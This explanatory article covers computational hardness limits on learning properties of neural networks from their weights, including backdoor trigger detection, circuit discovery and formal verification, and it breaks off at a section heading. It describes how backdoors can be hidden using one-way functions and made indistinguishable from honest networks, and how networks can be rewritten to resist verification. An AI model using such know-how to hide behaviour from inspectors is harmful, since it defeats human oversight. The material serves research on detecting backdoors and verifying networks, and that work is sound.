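# What can be efficiently learned from a neural network's weights, and where computational hardness sets limits

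## What does it mean to recover a property of a network from its weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input. Working out what it would do on inputs nobody has tried, or how it arrives at its outputs, is a separate problem that two fields study. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability analyse the parts of trained networks to find out how they work. Computational complexity theorists study how much time problems take to solve, and they have proved that several natural questions about networks have no fast general solution, provided certain widely held assumptions are true.

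*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The paper divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. Its definition puts no limit on how long this may take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson added a limit in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in December 2025, when he asked what one can learn in polynomial time from a deep network's weights "beyond what you could learn from black-box access".

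*Black-box access* to a network means you can only choose inputs and see the outputs. *White-box access* means you have the network's full description: its architecture (how its parts connect) and every weight. Anyone with white-box access can also run the network, so the weights can only add to what experiments show. Aaronson asks how much they add. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) isolates the same difference in an experiment where language models audit clinical prediction networks. Some auditors get a calculator and the weights, while others get a calculator and only the network's predictions. A computation is *efficient*, or runs in *polynomial time*, if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem.

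### A network small enough to read

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a further number called the bias. *NN Review*, a set of university course slides (Whitney, 2026), gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. For inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so 0.87 would stay 0.87 and −0.87 would become 0.

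In a feedforward network the neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs, with no loops. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write the whole computation as one rule that repeats at every layer *ℓ* after the first:

*z*(*ℓ*) = *b*(*ℓ*) + *W*(*ℓ*) · σ(*z*(*ℓ* − 1))

Here *W*(*ℓ*) is the table of weights at that layer, *b*(*ℓ*) the list of biases, σ the activation function and *z*(*ℓ*) the list of sums. The first layer uses the input itself in place of σ(*z*(*ℓ* − 1)). Once *W* and *b* have their values at every layer, nothing about the function remains open. (People usually count the biases among the weights.)

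Take a network with three inputs, each of them 0 or 1, three ReLU neurons and one output *y*:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)
- *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + 5*h*₃

On the input (1, 0, 0) the neurons give 1, 0 and 0, so *y* = 1. On (1, 1, 0) they give 2, 1 and 0, so *y* = 2 − 2 = 0. The first two neurons together compute whether exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1, and on seven of the eight possible inputs the network outputs just that. On the eighth, (1, 1, 1), the third neuron is also active, and *y* = 2 − 2 + 5 = 5. Suppose any output above 3 is harmful.

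The third neuron behaves like a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a network shows only in response to a particular *trigger*, which can be an input or a change to an input. In the example, the trigger is the input (1, 1, 1), or the change of switching *x*₃ on while the other two are on. In a language model, it could be a phrase. Backdoors need not be malicious. Aaronson imagines developers who train in a secret instruction, ROSEBUD456, that makes a dangerous model shut itself off, and hide it so well that the model cannot find it by examining its own weights.

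With eight possible inputs, black-box access is enough to find the trigger. But if the network has 100 inputs and the third neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ + … + *x*₁₀₀ − 99), which is zero unless every input is on, a tester with black-box access has about 10³⁰ combinations to try. At a billion tries a second, that takes about 40 trillion years. Someone reading the weights sees a row of a hundred ones and a bias of −99, and knows the trigger at once. Tools that look at a network's internal activity while it runs do not solve this problem on their own because, as *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out, they cannot detect hidden behaviour unless the user knows which inputs to probe.

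This network is easy to read because its weights are small whole numbers and each neuron does one thing. Infinitely many other sets of weights describe the same function. For example, if you double a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, the output stays the same. Larger rearrangements can spread one neuron's function over thousands of neurons. Training doesn't select for a tidy description. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons in trained networks tend to respond to several kinds of feature. They also cite a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that learned to use Fourier transforms to add numbers on a clock face, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect. *Computation, not weight access* reports, however, that in an earlier demonstration OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra read very small networks from their raw weights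 alone.

### The properties one may ask about

The question "What does this network do?" is too vague to have a well-defined difficulty. The more specific questions below differ greatly in what it takes to answer them.

| Question | Answer for the example network | What an answer takes in general |
|---|---|---|
| What is the output on one given input? | 0 on (1, 1, 0) | One run of the network |
| Does some input give a bad output? | Yes: (1, 1, 1) | A search for one bad input |
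| Are all inputs safe? | No | A way to rule out every bad input |
| What is the average output? | 9/8, or 1.125, over the eight inputs | A sum over all inputs, or an estimate |
| How often does a rare output occur? | The output 5 occurs on one input in eight | A count over all inputs, or an estimate |
| Which parts do the work? | *h*₁ and *h*₂ suffice on every input but (1, 1, 1) | A search through combinations of parts |
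| Did someone tamper with the network? | The weights alone do not settle it | A comparison with honestly trained networks |

Outputs, averages and frequencies depend only on the function a network computes. Two networks that agree on every input share them, however different their weights, and a tester with black-box access and unlimited time could establish them all. Which parts of a network produce a behaviour depends on its particular weights, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways. (Interpretability researchers call the part that suffices for one behaviour a "circuit"; *subnetwork circuit* is less ambiguous, since complexity theorists use "Boolean circuit" for a computation built from logic gates.) Whether a network was tampered with depends on its history. An attacker may have added *h*₃ to the example, but honest training on data that happened to pair (1,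 1, 1) with the number 5 could have produced the same sixteen numbers.

Sampling needs only black-box access and estimates averages well. If we run the network on random inputs and take the mean output, the typical error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. Sampling is bad at detecting rare events. If a harmful output occurs on one input in a billion, a million random runs have about a 99.9% chance of missing it. The rare output also barely changes the average unless it is enormous.

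A computer could eventually answer all these questions about behaviour, because it can run a feedforward network with a finite set of possible inputs on every one of them. For arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding what they compute, even with unlimited time, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls in the blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025). For these networks, the only obstacle is time, because 300 inputs that are each 0 or 1 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow is pessimistic about doing much better with trained networks, and thinks that for the most part people can only look at their inputs and outputs.

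### Easy to check, hard to find

Running a network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is polynomial. Trying every possible input takes exponential time, because each additional 0-or-1 entry in the input doubles the number of inputs to try. Complexity theorists write *P* for the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

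*NP* is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that one can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does in an instant. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Asking whether some input makes a network give a bad output is also an NP problem, because the bad input is the proof and running the network on it once checks it.

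"Are all inputs safe?" belongs to the mirror-image class, *coNP*, in which a "no" has a proof that one can check quickly. Here, that proof is a single unsafe input. A "yes" may be harder to prove. A list of all eight runs is enough for the example network, but the corresponding list for 300 inputs would be far too long to check. Most theorists believe that some problems in coNP have no short proofs of "yes" at all, so a safety inspector may have no short way to show that a large network is safe.

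Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*. A reduction efficiently translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, finding a group of a given size in which no two people are friends reduces to finding a group of that size in which everyone is friends with everyone else. The translation turns every pair of friends into strangers and every pair of strangers into friends. A fast method for finding groups of friends would then also find groups of strangers, so finding friends is at least as hard as finding strangers. In this case, the translation also works in the other direction. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. Aaronson gives the example of deciding whether some input makes a network output 1.

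NP-hardness is a *worst-case* statement. It means that no efficient method works for every network (assuming that P and NP differ), and a few contrived networks are enough to make it true. An *average-case* statement concerns typical networks from a stated distribution. For instance, Dunbar and Aaronson study networks whose weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. Aaronson notes that with some activation functions such a network almost always computes a nearly constant function, so a question that is interesting for one family of random networks can be pointless for another. Trained networks fit neither description well, because they are not the worst possible networks and nobody can write down the distribution from which training draws them.

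Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because a code that is only rarely hard to break gives no protection. Its basic ingredient is the *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, even on typical outputs. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Konstantin Kakaes points out in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that online encryption depends on how hard it is to recover the primes from their product. Aaronson uses another candidate, raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after division. For example, we can compute 3¹³ modulo 17 by squaring repeatedly to get 3² = 9, 3⁴ = 13 and 3⁸ = 16, then multiplying 16 × 13 × 3 and keeping the remainder, 12. Recovering the exponent 13 from 12 is easy with numbers this small, but nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

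Cryptography is relevant because a network's layers can compute a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, a network could give a bad output only when a one-way function of its input equals a stored number. Someone who reads the weights may see the function, the stored number and the comparison, and still be unable to find an input that triggers the bad output, because that would require inverting the function.

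Hiding that there is anything to find is harder than hiding what it is. Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient test can tell samples from them apart noticeably better than by guessing. For example, a good pseudorandom generator stretches a secret seed of 128 random bits into a million bits that pass for random. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a computer with unlimited time could detect its output by trying every seed, but no efficient test can. The same definition makes the question about tampering precise. A coin flip decides whether an inspector receives an honestly trained network or one with a backdoor, and the inspector must say which it is. If the two distributions of networks are computationally indistinguishable, no efficient inspector will be right noticeably more than half the time, even with full access to the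 weights.

### What a hardness result rules out

Nearly all of these hardness results depend on unproven assumptions. Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December 2026 that whether P equals NP was still an open question. Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs settling an algebraic relative of it, VP versus VNP, a little over a week earlier. If P equalled NP, there would be an efficient algorithm for finding a bad input, and one-way functions could not exist. Almost nobody expects this, but Fortnow conceded in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds without assumptions.

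The cryptographic assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, and so riskier. One-way functions might not exist even if P ≠ NP, and any particular candidate might turn out to be easy to invert. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but said the findings do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A theorem of the form "if this scheme is secure, no efficient inspector can find the backdoor" remains true if someone breaks the scheme, but it is no longer a reason to think the backdoor is hard to find.

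Even when its assumption holds, a hardness result rules out only a method that is efficient and always works, so a method may still succeed on the network at hand. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), he goes further, saying that with today's algorithms people rarely meet an NP-complete problem (one that is both NP-hard and in NP) that they cannot solve unless they go looking for one. This is a good reason to try on a network that nobody built to resist inspection. It is much weaker reassurance about backdoors, because an attacker who wants to hide one has good reason to look for hard cases.

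## Which exact questions about a network's behaviour are NP-hard or harder?

Deciding whether some input makes a network give a particular output is NP-hard. The usual proof reduces 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, to this question by encoding any 3-SAT formula in a network's weights. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or", and a term is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether the formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true.

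### A formula made of neurons

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. If the three terms of a clause have the values *a*, *b* and *c*, then

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

equals 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise. The value of "not *x*" is 1 − *x*. Take the formula

(*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃) and (not *x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃).

Filling in the terms gives one neuron per clause:

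- *g*₁ = ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃)
- *g*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 1)
- *g*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − 1)
- *y* = 3 − *g*₁ − *g*₂ − *g*₃

Each neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if the clause is true, so *y* is the number of true clauses. On the input (1, 0, 1), the three sums are −1, 1 and −1, so the second clause is false and *y* = 2. On (1, 1, 1), the sums are −2, 0 and 0, so all three clauses are true, *y* = 3, and the formula is satisfiable.

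The same recipe turns a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses into a network with *n* inputs and *m* neurons, in a single pass through the formula. An efficient algorithm that could always tell whether some input of 0s and 1s makes the output equal to *m* would therefore solve 3-SAT. The network needs only one hidden layer, and its weights are all 1, −1 or 0. Anyone who reads the weights can recover the formula and say exactly what each neuron does, but may still be unable to tell whether the output ever reaches *m*.

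The construction fails if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. At (½, ½, ½) every term is ½, so the terms of each clause add up to 1½, every neuron outputs 0, and the network outputs *m* even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Extra neurons are needed to penalise in-between values. For example, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 but positive everywhere between them. The sum of this expression over all the variables gives a second output, and the question becomes whether some input makes the first output *m* and the second 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks with real-valued inputs is NP-complete.

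Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds the rounding into the network instead. Each variable *x* produces two signals. The "true" signal is 0 up to *x* = ½ and then rises to 1 at *x* = 1. The "false" signal falls from 1 at *x* = 0 to 0 at *x* = ½ and stays there. An input of 0.9, for example, gives a "true" signal of 0.8 and a "false" signal of 0. Since the two signals are never positive together, no real-valued input can score higher than the 0-or-1 input it rounds to.

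The problem is still in NP with real-valued inputs, though this is less obvious because a bad input might need endlessly many decimal places. The short proof of "yes" is a list of which neurons are active (have a positive sum). Once that list is fixed, every remaining condition is a linear equation or inequality, and linear programming efficiently finds an input that meets them all or shows that none exists.

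If a network computes *y*, the number of true clauses in a formula with *m* clauses, then passing *y* through one more neuron, ReLU(*y* − (*m* − 1)), gives a network that outputs zero on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a network always outputs zero is therefore coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in coNP. Deciding whether two networks with different weights compute the same function is also coNP-complete, because one of them could be a network that always outputs zero.

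### Explaining a single decision

Someone who holds the weights may want to know why a network gave the answer it did on one input. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard this is for different kinds of model. Their models take 0-or-1 inputs and give a 0-or-1 answer, and they ask three questions about a given input:

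- *Minimum change required*: can you change the answer by changing at most *k* entries of the input?
- *Checking a sufficient reason*: if you keep a given set of entries as they are, does the answer stay the same whatever the other entries are?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* entries?

For the earlier three-input example network, the answer is "harmful" on (1, 1, 1) and "harmless" on every other input. On (1, 1, 1), changing any one entry changes the answer, and the only sufficient reason consists of all three entries. On (0, 0, 0), changing the answer requires changing all three entries, and any single entry is a sufficient reason because one zero is enough to keep the output harmless. Researchers look for the smallest sufficient reasons because they generally consider smaller explanations easier to interpret, as *Unifying Formal Explanations*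 (2026) notes.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂P-complete |

A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one input entry at a time and never tests the same entry twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs 1 if its weighted sum, including the bias, is at least zero. Σ₂P ("sigma-two-P") is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where one can quickly check any single case.

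Perceptrons are easy because each input entry contributes separately to the sum. With weights 4, 3, −2 and 1 and a bias of −5, the input (1, 1, 0, 1) gives 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 − 5 = 3, so the answer is 1. Changing the four entries one at a time would lower the sum by 4, 3, 2 and 1. We can change the answer in the fewest steps by starting with the entry that lowers the sum most. Here, changing the first entry is enough, since 3 − 4 is negative. We can find the smallest sufficient reason by fixing entries, most influential first, until the rest cannot change the answer. If we fix only the first entry, the others can lower the sum by 6, to −3, and change the answer. If we fix the first two, the others can lower it by only 3, to 0, and the answer stays 1. Sorting the entries by influence therefore answers all three questions.

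Sorting does not work for a network with hidden layers, because the effect of one entry depends on the others. In the example network, switching *x*₃ on does nothing unless *x*₁ and *x*₂ are already on. A decision diagram also has such interactions, but an algorithm can work backwards from the ends of the flow chart to find the fewest changes that lead to a different answer. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision diagram is hard because there are exponentially many sets of entries to choose from, although each set is easy to check. A multilayer network has exponentially many sets too, and checking whether even one is sufficient is coNP-complete. The search for a minimal subnetwork circuit similarly involves exponentially many candidates that are hard to check, but each candidate is a set of network parts instead of input entries.

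The table does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, since the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues separated them using a finer scale of difficulty that treats the number of changed entries as small compared with the network. On that scale, the minimum-change question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given an unproven assumption and a limit on the number of digits in each weight. They use computing time to make precise the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, without claiming that it is the right definition of interpretability. Computing time doesn't rank linear models against trees, because the order depends on the question. For example, counting how many inputs get a certain answer is easy for decision diagrams and hard for perceptrons.

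### Realistic inputs and whole-model explanations

One objection to these definitions is that they cover every possible input, though most never occur. Suppose a classifier tells images of 0 from images of 1. Certain pixels may determine the answer for every realistic image, but not for an image whose other pixels show part of a cat. Those pixels are then not a sufficient reason, although they explain the decision well for practical purposes. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that count only the inputs a second model accepts as realistic.

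In the worst case, this does not make explanations easier to find, since the detector might accept everything, which leaves the original problem. It can make them harder to find, because the difficulty of explaining the detector carries over to the classifier and detector together. If the detector is a multilayer network, the minimum-change question goes from solvable in polynomial time to NP-complete for both decision diagrams and perceptrons, and finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ₂P-complete for both. If the classifier is a multilayer network, the entries in the table stay the same.

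The minimum-change question is NP-complete even for a perceptron paired with a perceptron detector. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target (for instance, 5 and 11 from the list 3, 5, 8, 11 add up to 16). Changing an input entry corresponds to picking a number from the list. The classifier's answer changes only if the picked numbers total at least the target, and the detector accepts the input only if they total at most the target, so they must add up to exactly the target.

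These proofs allow any detector. The inputs in a particular application may well exclude whatever makes a network hard to explain, but one would have to show this for that application. Amir and colleagues also point out that a good detector is hard to get, since recognising realistic inputs is often harder than classifying them.

One can also ask which input entries matter to the model as a whole. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a *global* sufficient reason as a set of entries that settles the answer on every input. They found that the smallest one is easier to find than its counterpart for a single input in some models, and harder in others:

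| Minimum sufficient reason | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Perceptrons | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂P-complete | coNP-complete |

A single input can have many minimal sufficient reasons (sets from which you cannot drop any entry), in the worst case about 2ⁿ/√*n* for *n* entries. Bassan and colleagues proved that there is only one minimal global reason. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the entries and trying to remove each one, in any order, checking each time whether the remaining entries still determine the output. For a multilayer network this takes *n* checks, each a coNP problem of the kind that existing verification software tries to solve. For a perceptron, whether an entry ever matters depends on whether the other weights can bring the sum close enough to the threshold, which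 is a form of subset sum.

The global question is easier for multilayer networks partly because it requires a less detailed explanation. An entry belongs to the global reason if changing it alone would change the network's output on at least one input. All three entries in the example network qualify, so the explanation is only that every entry matters.

### Deciding whether a trigger exists

In a common type of image backdoor, the trigger is a patch, a fixed group of pixels that an attacker overwrites with particular values. The network then puts the image in the attacker's chosen class, whatever the rest of the image shows. Wurm proved in September 2026 that deciding whether such a patch exists for a given region and target class is Σ₂P-complete for ReLU networks, provided that the permitted pixel values come from a finite list.

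Deciding whether there exists a patch such that the network assigns every input carrying it to the target class is not obviously in NP. Checking a proposed patch means verifying this for every input that carries it, and that check is coNP-complete by itself.

The clause network from the start of this section shows how the two parts interact if it has a fourth clause, (not *x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃), and outputs "A" when all four clauses are true and "B" otherwise. The attacker wants "B" and controls *x*₁ and *x*₂. The patch *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 is a trigger, because the second clause is false when *x*₃ = 1 and the fourth is false when *x*₃ = 0. The patch *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1 is not a trigger, because *x*₃ = 1 makes every clause true. In general, a patch works if no setting of the remaining variables satisfies the formula. Checking every case takes eight runs here. With 100 entries in the patch and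 100 outside it, there are about 10³⁰ patches, each with about 10³⁰ inputs to check.

Suppose the inspector had a perfect verifier that could instantly determine whether all inputs in a given set receive a given class. One call would settle whether a particular patch works, but a patch of 25 pixels with 256 brightness levels can have about 10⁶⁰ different contents. Wurm points out that if a polynomial number of calls were always enough, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP and adds a level for each further alternation between "there exists" and "for all". Complexity theorists generally expect each level to be harder than the one below it. If they are right, the theorem implies that no efficient method can replace the search for patches in every case. Practical detectors use heuristics to search for likely patches.

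The theorem is about whether a trigger exists, not how it arose, which can't be determined from the weights alone. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it also doesn't give an attacker a way to build a network whose trigger is hard to find.

Many detectors let pixel values vary continuously so that they can improve a candidate patch in small steps, but this can change the answer. In the network with "true" and "false" signals, a value of ½ switches both signals off, so a variable can be neither true nor false. The clause (*u* or not *u* or *u*) is true whenever *u* is 0 or 1, so no patch of zeros and ones can make it false. Setting *u* = ½ does make it false, so a continuous search would report a trigger that no permitted patch can produce. Wurm suggests this may be why such detectors sometimes "reconstruct" triggers that nobody planted. That is a guess based on one tiny formula, and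 nobody has shown that detectors fail for this reason on trained networks. It is not known whether the continuous version of the question is also Σ₂P-hard.

Wurm classifies several other security properties of ReLU networks in the same way. Π₂P is defined like Σ₂P, but with "for all" before "there exists".

| Property | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Is the output independent of the secret part of the input? | coNP-complete |
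| Monotonicity | Does raising one input never lower the output? | coNP-complete |
| Counterfactual fairness | Does the class stay the same when a protected attribute changes? | coNP-complete |
| Inversion | Do all inputs that lead to a given range of outputs lie close together? | coNP-complete |
| Universal vulnerability | Does every input have a small change that alters its class? | In Π₂P; hardness open |
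| Output indistinguishability | Do two groups of inputs produce nearly the same set of outputs? | In Π₂P; hardness open |
| Watermark removal | Can a small network match the original on ordinary inputs but fail its owner's ownership test? | In Σ₂P if weights have limited length; hardness open |
| Repair | Can changing at most *k* weights make every input safe? | In Σ₂P if new weights come from a finite grid; hardness open |
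| Weight faults | Can errors in the stored weights lead to an unsafe output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

Weight faults lead to a different kind of mathematics. When the weights are known, they multiply the unknown inputs by constants, and the equations stay linear within each pattern of active neurons. When the weights are uncertain too, the equations contain products of unknowns. The class ∃ℝ consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP, and theorists think it is larger. The fault question is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with no activation function, whose exact verification is easy when the weights are certain, and even if the permitted errors are very small. (The proof needs some weights to serve two connections at once, as weights in image networks commonly do.)

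### What verification software can do

Exact verifiers work on many real networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The most direct method is to solve a linear problem for every combination of active and inactive ReLU neurons, but a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex avoids most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property being checked, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and temporarily lets some neurons violate the ReLU rule. It then corrects these neurons one by one, and only occasionally has to try both cases for a neuron. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that stops unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier specialised tools could handle about 10 to 20 in a single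 hidden layer. One of the properties is that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

The best current tools calculate a range for each neuron's sum from the ranges of the inputs. If all three inputs of the example network lie between 0 and 0.1, the sums in the second and third neurons are at most −0.8 and −1.7, so both neurons are off and the output cannot exceed 0.2. That proves the network safe on this region without considering any cases. If the inputs range from 0 to 1, the third neuron's sum ranges from −2 to 1, so the neuron can be on or off and the tool has to split the problem into cases. Verifying a small neighbourhood of one input is therefore usually much easier than verifying the whole input space.

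Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well such tools now perform. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program, entered as a baseline, solved 1,551. The networks vary greatly in size:

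| Problem set | Weights and biases | What the tool has to check | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence get the same class | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave its class the same | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image leave its class the same | 100 seconds |
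| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values of an image leave its class the same | 20 minutes on average |

The organisers and participants chose problems that suited the tools, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. For example, the team that proposed the vision transformers cut them down to two or three layers because full-sized ones are very hard to verify. It also removed the images that a basic method could handle and those for which a standard attack found a counterexample. Most of the image problems concern small neighbourhoods of particular images. One set, cersyve, covers every state that a control system can be in, but its networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights.

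Some small questions still take too long to answer. Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers that he had trained to be provably robust. It had 1,000 seconds per question and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. The failure rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks, so training and architecture make a large difference.

Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons can be either on or off, without changing the function it computes. Its developers use it to produce harder test problems, but an attacker could rewrite a network in the same way before handing it over. Random noise does not reliably remove the difficulty. Wurm cites a 2026 proof by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no exact verification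 algorithm is both always correct and polynomial-time on average after a small random change to every weight.

The networks in the table are all far smaller than a large language model. The safeNLP problems involve sentences, but a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes 30 of those numbers as input. All the competition's problems are also about whether a counterexample exists. A tool that solved them all could only check a proposed trigger, and would still need a way to search for one.

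## Is it also hard to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour?

Finding the smallest part of a network that reproduces its behaviour is NP-hard, even for a single input and a network with four layers. Some weaker versions of the task have fast algorithms, but the circuits they find can include neurons that contribute nothing. A circuit that fits every example a researcher tries can also leave out a neuron that matters on other inputs.

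### Exact versions of the task

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) formulates the usual tasks of mechanistic interpretability as exact problems about feedforward ReLU networks. Removing a neuron means setting its output to zero. A set of neurons is *sufficient* for an input if removing all the other neurons leaves the network's output on that input unchanged. A subnetwork circuit is a sufficient set. The whole network is also sufficient, because there are no other neurons to remove.

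The earlier example network outputs *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + 5*h*₃. On (1, 0, 0), *h*₂ and *h*₃ are 0, so *h*₁ alone is sufficient to reproduce the output. On (1, 1, 1), *h*₁ and −2*h*₂ cancel, so *h*₃ alone gives the output of 5. Reproducing the output on all eight inputs requires all three neurons.

A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and *minimum* if no sufficient set anywhere in the network has fewer neurons. Removing neurons one at a time is not enough to show that a set is minimal. On (1, 1, 0), *h*₁ and −2*h*₂ cancel again and *y* = 0. If we keep only *h*₁ and *h*₂, removing just *h*₁ gives −2 and removing just *h*₂ gives 2, but removing both gives 0, so the set is not minimal.

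Adolfi and colleagues define several related tasks:

- *Ablation*: find at most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output. On (1, 0, 0), removing *h*₁ does.
- *Clamping*: find at most *k* neurons that change the output when you hold them at a given value. On (1, 0, 0), holding *h*₃ at 1 raises the output from 1 to 6.
- *Patching*: find at most *k* neurons such that copying their values from a run on one input reproduces that run's output on other inputs. Copying *h*₃ from the run on (1, 1, 1) into the run on (1, 1, 0) raises the output from 0 to 5.
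- *Necessity*: find at most *k* neurons that include at least one member of every sufficient set.
- *Robustness*: decide whether the output stays the same when you remove any *k* or fewer neurons from a given group.

| Task | For one input | For all inputs | Efficient approximation? | Hard even with few layers and small *k*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set of at most *k* neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂P-complete | No | Yes |
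| Minimal sufficient set of at most *k* neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂P | Open | Yes |
| Minimal sufficient set of any size | Open | Open | – | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient set | Polynomial | Open | – | – |
| Ablation, clamping or patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂P | No | Yes |
| Necessity | NP-hard, in Σ₂P | NP-hard, in Σ₂P | No | Yes |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂P | Open | Yes |

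Under standard assumptions, the "no" entries also rule out several kinds of approximation. No efficient method always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. No efficient randomised method is nearly always right either. For sufficient sets, these results do not rule out an efficient method whose answer is always at most, say, ten times too large.

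Some questions about neurons are easy to answer. To find neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another, a researcher only has to run the network on both lists and compare the activity. Checking robustness for one input is also feasible if the group of neurons is small, because one can try removing every combination of neurons in it.

### A group of friends made of neurons

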